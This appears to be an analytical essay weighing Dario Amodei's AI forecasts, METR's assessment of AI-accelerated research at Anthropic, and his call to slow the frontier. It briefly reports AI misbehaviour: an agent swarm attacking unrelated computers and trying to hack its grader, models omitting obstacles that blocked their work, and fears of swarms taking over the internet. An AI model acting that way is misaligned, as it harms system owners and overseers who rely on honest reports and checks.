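In February 2026 he told Patel that it had happened, "at least at some places", and named Anthropic and many users of its models. His essays are less definite. In January he wrote that AI was writing "much of the code at Anthropic", and all or almost all of it for some engineers there. In June, fifteen months after the forecast, he wrote only that models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, the ones furthest ahead. The forecast almost certainly failed for programming in general. It may well have come true at Anthropic, but he gave no date for when the company passed 90%.

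Amodei also told Patel that people had misunderstood what he was predicting. He set out a series of stages:

1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes all of them.
3. AI does 90% of whole engineering tasks, including setting up systems, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does all of the tasks that engineers do today.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

He said people had heard the first and thought he meant the last. He has a good case, because in March 2025 he had already said that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether the design was secure, and that they would be more productive in the meantime. But his forecast then did not include the qualification "at some places".

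Amodei himself now stresses that lines of code are a weak measure. If an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI does 90% of that work, it frees 36% of the week. The engineer's output then rises by at most 56%, and by less if checking the AI's work takes time. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

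### What counts as powerful AI

Amodei's most important dates are for "powerful AI". He defined the term in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeated the definition almost word for word in January 2026. The definition has six parts, and models meet some of them much more clearly than others.

| Requirement | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so that it can prove unsolved theorems, write difficult codebases from scratch and write extremely good novels | Met for theorems; unclear for most fields |
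| Uses text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet with more skill than the most capable people | Has the tools; skill falls short or is unproven |
| Works alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to | Partly met |
| Has no body, but can control laboratory equipment, robots and other tools through a computer | Unclear |
| Can run as millions of copies on the hardware that trained it, at 10 to 100 times human speed | Speed met; number plausible |
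| Copies can work separately or together, as people do | Met in some research |

The evidence is strongest in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's account of where the method came from. In December an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by constructing a counterexample, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras's *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). Both results go well beyond what Amodei could cite in January, when he wrote that models were "beginning to make progress" on unsolved problems.

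They don't settle the first requirement, which also covers biology, engineering and writing. Amodei's own doubts were about work like writing a novel, which computers can't check the way they can check a proof. Capability indexes don't help much either. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's own version of its Capabilities Index in November 2026, but no score on it corresponds to a Nobel Prize winner.

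Models have quickly become better at working alone. In January Amodei cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. By December the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Models are weaker at asking for clarification. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models were more likely than their predecessor not to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

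Amodei told Patel in February that scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. He also said that models were not yet reliable enough at computer use, and that this was holding back their use. The requirement is more skill than the best people have, which a high score on OSWorld would not establish.

A rough calculation makes the million copies plausible. If a training run uses 10^26 operations over 90 days, its hardware performs about 1.3 × 10^19 operations a second. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes 50 tokens a second, or a page in roughly 13 seconds, needs about 10^13 operations a second. The training hardware could therefore run about 1.3 million copies. The real number would be lower, perhaps by several times, because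 chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training.

*Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, a short review hosted by the Public Knowledge Project, assessed a similar list earlier in 2026. It concluded that models already had the speed in some domains and had made good progress with digital tools, but that superior intelligence, long autonomous work and coordination among copies were still significant obstacles. The Navier–Stokes result has since weakened the point about coordination. The review also criticised Amodei for leaving out robust generalisation and world models.

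In February 2026 Amodei gave Patel a simpler test. He said that if the "country of geniuses in a data center" existed, everyone in the room and everyone in Washington would know it. By that standard it hasn't arrived, though AI systems already meet much of the written definition.

### How the date has moved

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", though it might also take much longer. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he told *The Wall Street Journal* that he didn't know whether AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would come by 2027, but he did not expect it to take much longer than that. Two months later, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, and able to do any remote work, were two, three or maybe four years away. He put his confidence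 at 70% or 80%. The same month, Anthropic gave the White House a date of late 2026 or early 2027, at or before the start of Amodei's range.

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that there was a decent chance of powerful AI in one to two years. In June he called it likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". In the 20 months between October 2024 and June 2026, the near end of his range slipped 17 months, from January 2026 to about June 2027. This slip is the best evidence for the complaint that powerful AI is always a year or two away.

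But the comparison is a little unfair, because the 2024 date was the earliest he thought possible and the 2026 date was one he thought likely. His record looks steadier if the comparison starts in March 2025, when he gave a range of 2027 to 2029. His forecasts since then have stayed close to the early part of that range.

Amodei has remembered his 2024 forecast as firmer than it was. In February 2026 he told Patel that he had written that powerful AI would come "in 2026, maybe 2027". The press has also made his later forecasts sound firmer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported his "strong belief" that powerful AI would come within a year or two, but in the essay it was reporting on, he had said he was not assuming that it definitely would.

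The February interview contains his most explicit probabilities, and they don't all agree. He gave 90% for powerful AI within ten years, and later in the conversation 95% or 99%. He described one to three years as a hunch at about even odds, then said he had "very high conviction" that it would come within a few years. If we take his considered view to be 50% by early 2029 and 90% by early 2036, a miss in 2029 would hardly count against his forecast. Of the remaining 50 percentage points, 40 would fall in the next seven years, so he could still give 80% for 2036.

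These odds are also less unusual than the headlines suggest. In a debate with Amodei in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he was still on about the same timeline, a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade, according to a transcript by Versolexis. Their definitions differ, but their even-odds dates are only about two years apart.

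### Salesmanship, vagueness and admitted errors

Anthropic raises money and sells models on the prospect that AI will become far more capable, so Amodei, its chief executive, gains when people believe his forecasts. He acknowledged in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI companies praising their technology can come off like propagandists, and wrote that too much "talking your book" is bad for the soul. Warnings about AI can also help a company by encouraging rules that its rivals dislike. In 2025 Amodei angrily denied accusations from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that he was seeking to control the AI industry (Fortune, 2025).

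Patel asked whether Anthropic spends money as if it believed the forecasts, which is a better test than guessing at motives. A company expecting a country of geniuses within a couple of years should want the largest data centre it can get, but Amodei had been stressing how responsibly Anthropic was buying compute. Patel thought this caution would suit someone with more moderate timelines. Amodei answered that he was much surer of the technology than of how soon customers would pay for it, and that being wrong by a year could bankrupt the company. The answer is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't learn much from Anthropic's spending about how sincerely he believes the dates.

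The charge of vagueness is stronger, but it applies much more to his forecasts than to his definition of powerful AI, which he has kept fixed for two years and which is more detailed than most. The wording of the forecasts shifts between "could", "decent chance", "likely" and "a few years", all of which are hard to score, and he narrowed the forecast about code after it fell due. He and his company have also supplied most of the evidence on whether his forecasts came true.

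Against this, he has put numbers on several forecasts and has been open about his mistakes. In 2023 he told Patel that his theoretical pictures of the future had been wrong about most things, and that being right about 10% still put a person well ahead of many others. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI might stop improving within months, and that people might then laugh at him for ten years. In September 2026 he said he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress, according to the title of a video accompanying CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI...* (2026). Seven months earlier he had told Patel that progress was about what he expected. If the later remark is more accurate, he expected too little progress, which would be surprising if he were inflating his forecasts to raise money.

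The forecasts due in 2027 and 2028 may be harder to judge than the earlier ones. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down and warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet. In 2023 he had named a deliberate slowdown as the main thing that could make his forecast fail. If companies do as he asks and powerful AI comes late, it will be hard to tell whether he misread the trend or the slowdown he called for contributed to the delay.

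## From capable models to economic change and faster AI research

Amodei expects powerful AI to change the economy quickly, but not immediately. In February 2026 he told Patel that there are two fast exponentials. The first is the growth in models' capabilities, and the second, which follows it, is diffusion, the spread of the technology through firms and the economy. He thought AI would spread much faster than any earlier technology, but that this would still take time.

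His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which a developer can set up easily. Startups and enthusiasts adopt such a product many months before, say, a large food company does. There, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, managers have to decide that it is worth perhaps $50 million, and someone has to plan the rollout to 3,000 developers.

Patel replied that "diffusion is cope", an excuse people use when a model can't do something. He argued that a model should be easier to take on than a new employee, because it can read all of a company's messages in minutes and the company can copy a model it has already vetted instead of risking a bad hire. Yet companies hire people all the time, and pay them more than $50 trillion a year. Amodei agreed that current models were not "basically at AGI" (human-level AI), and that slow adoption was not all that held them back. It is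 hard to tell from outside whether slow adoption or an inadequate model is the cause, because a company without AI may be waiting for its lawyers or may have tried a model and found it not good enough. Patel had tried models himself and found that they did "a seven-out-of-ten job" of picking clips from his transcripts, and he had no way to help them improve as he could with an employee.

### What intelligence can't speed up

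Some delays would remain even if every company adopted AI at once. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei listed five things that limit what more intelligence can achieve:

- Physical processes take time. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and so does much laboratory work.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few high-energy experiments to choose between them.
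- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People have laws, habits and institutions that restrict what an AI system may do or how fast others will accept it.
- Physical law sets absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

He expected AI to find ways around most of these over time, though not around physical law. He estimated that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about ten times.

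Clinical trials are an example of a limit that AI could partly remove. Amodei argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, and it takes many patients to distinguish a slight benefit from chance. With the usual statistical standards, a trial comparing two groups needs about 16/d² patients in each, where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with a d of 0.1 needs about 1,600 patients per group, and a strong one with a d of 0.8 needs 25. AI that designed much more effective drugs would therefore greatly shorten recruitment. It would also save the years that companies now spend testing drugs that turn out not to work. But a trial that measures survival after five years would still take five years, unless regulators accepted an earlier sign that the drug works.

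Distribution comes after that. Amodei reminded Patel that it took a year and a half to get the COVID vaccine to everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio 50 years after getting a vaccine.

Some online readers of the essay thought Amodei had been too cautious. They objected that he describes millions of AI systems at the level of Nobel Prize winners and then assumes that progress more or less stops there, although these systems could work on building better ones. This is a reasonable criticism of the 2024 essay, because most of the five limits depend on how capable the AI is. A much more capable AI might learn more from the same scarce data, or replace some experiments with simulations. The criticism applies less to his later writing, which gives AI's ability to build its successors a central place.

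### How much compute to buy

Uncertainty about diffusion is expensive when a company has to order data centres a year or two before it needs them. Amodei said Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. If revenue started 2026 at $10 billion a year and kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could order compute to match that revenue, at $1 trillion a year for five years.

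But if the growth came a year late, revenue at the end of 2027 would be $100 billion, against a compute bill of $1 trillion. With fivefold annual growth, revenue would be $250 billion. Amodei said that even $800 billion would mean bankruptcy, and revenue would fall to that level if it grew about 8.9 times a year instead of ten. If Anthropic buys too little compute, it loses sales and has less for research, but it survives. He therefore planned for hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, not trillions.

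Patel did not think this fitted the forecast. He said he would gladly spend $5 trillion on compute to run an actual country of geniuses. He argued that the geniuses could start their own companies or improve AI if banks and drug companies were slow to hire them.

Amodei answered that the world could not produce that much compute by mid-2027, and that the geniuses might arrive in 2028. He also questioned how much the extra research would help. Returns to compute are roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same benefit. Raising research from 50% to 70% of a company's compute multiplies research compute by 1.4, which brings only about 15% of the benefit of a tenfold increase, and spending $1 trillion instead of $300 billion would bring about half. Patel pointed out that half might matter a lot if a competitor had it.

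Amodei's better answer was about the industry as a whole. He estimated that it was building 10–15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that the figure was roughly tripling each year, to perhaps 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, that comes to $1–1.5 trillion in 2028 and $3–4.5 trillion in 2029. Together, AI companies would be spending about what his forecast implies, while each tried to avoid buying too much.

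Amodei also found it hard to see how the industry could fail to reach trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. In his slow case, revenue is in the low hundreds of billions when powerful AI arrives in 2028, and takes two more years to reach the trillions. Going from $300 billion to $2 trillion in two years requires revenue to grow about 2.6 times a year. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. The forecast therefore allows growth to slow considerably, though revenue would be growing from a far larger base. It also depends on the two-year lag. Earlier in the interview, Amodei said he could stretch the lag to five years, though he was sceptical of that. A five-year lag would delay trillions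 in revenue until 2033.

Anthropic was still growing about tenfold a year in the spring of 2026, according to Todd, while OpenAI was growing three- or fourfold. Amodei had used the tenfold rate in his example and expected it to fall somewhat during the year. He had to order compute in early 2026 for use at the end of 2027, so whether he bought the right amount depends on Anthropic's revenue then.

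### AI that helps to build AI

AI research could speed up sooner than medicine because much of it consists of writing code and running experiments on computers, and it doesn't require recruiting patients. If a model helps its developers build a better model, and that model helps even more with the next one, progress can compound. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

Steps that AI can't do limit the gain, as Amodei himself said, citing Amdahl's law. The law comes from computer design. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

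1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 60 for coding and analysis, and 40 for waiting on training runs and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 46 days, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. If the coding and analysis took no time at all, the project would still take 40 days, a speed-up of 2.5 times. If AI could also cut the other 40 days to 10, the maximum speed-up would rise to 10 times. The remaining human steps therefore matter more as the rest gets faster.

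In February 2026 Amodei estimated the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier, and expected it to snowball. Patel asked why, in that case, the company with the best coding model had not gained a lasting lead. He also asked why experienced programmers in a 2025 study had felt faster with AI while getting about 20% less done. Amodei answered that 5% had been too small to separate the companies, and that Anthropic could see its own gains in how often it launched better models.

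Figures for individual tasks are much larger. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but that this almost certainly overstated the real gain. Tom's Hardware reported that in an internal Anthropic test of speeding up training code, models made the code roughly three times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. Neither figure is a good guide to the speedup of the whole process, because the slower steps limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law).

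### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small team, equivalent to two to three full-time staff, spent more than eleven weeks at the company between mid-August and late October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR was not paid, but it received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

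METR concluded that Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low.

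METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

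Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Readers can check the index calculation, but they have to trust METR on the 80%. The public data are also less conclusive. As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at released models could argue that there was a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and that the trend was otherwise unchanged. That argument is much harder to maintain once internal models are included.

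Anthropic's public account was also more reassuring than its private one. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats an AI-caused doubling of research speed as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

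Amodei's 15–20% is an estimate of how much AI tools sped up Anthropic's work, while METR's doubling is an increase in how fast benchmark scores rose, for any reason, compared with an earlier period. As a rough conversion, if AI caused 80% of the increase from the old rate to 1.9 times that rate, scores would have risen at about 1.18 times the old rate without that contribution. AI would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. That is far more than 15–20%, but METR's figure came eight months later, and by Amodei's account the speed-up had tripled or quadrupled in the six months before February.

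Neither figure tells us how much more productive each researcher has become. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to work that out from the public version of the assessment. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better methods. If each used to supply half the growth and compute keeps its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double.
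2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the range at about four to nine times.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour over time, perhaps ten times as much by now.

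Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which seems to match but is weaker evidence than it looks. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and objected to its small sample and the framing of its questions. It also noted that people estimate their own speed-up poorly. The second step also assumes a particular formula, and a different weight for labour would change the answer a lot.

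### The call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, while METR was still at work, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking AI companies to go more slowly. Amodei (2026) argued first that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. His second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm, similarly misaligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

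He proposed three steps, each asking something of a different group:

1. Every leading AI company should give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would need government support because of legal obstacles.
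3. The United States and other democracies should try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and have outsiders confirm it, not that they should stop training models.

In 2023 Amodei told Patel that the main thing that could delay human-level AI was a deliberate slowdown for safety, and three years later he was asking for one. He says a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries him now, and studying them for it would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported a voluntary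 slowdown, and more than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government for regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

Anthropic is open to a charge of inconsistency. When METR published its assessment, AP (2026) reported that the company was rapidly accelerating "amid slowdown calls". Most of the year that METR measured came before the essay, which weakens the charge a little. But the only step Anthropic took alone in September was to admit evaluators, which doesn't slow anything down by itself. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic had said in June it would slow or pause only if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. Anthropic also dropped a planned METR check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

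At the end of November, Amodei (2026) defended the strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which argues that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practice. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Instead, he proposes legislation with outside audits and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

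Amodei admits the tension, but his argument for leading still has a weakness. Any company that trusts its own intentions can make the same argument, and if they all do, they all speed up. The proposed legislation would deal with this better than example alone, since it would bind rivals too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

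Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay but disagrees about how much time safety needs. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown would not be enough. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed and China raced ahead, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay in front.
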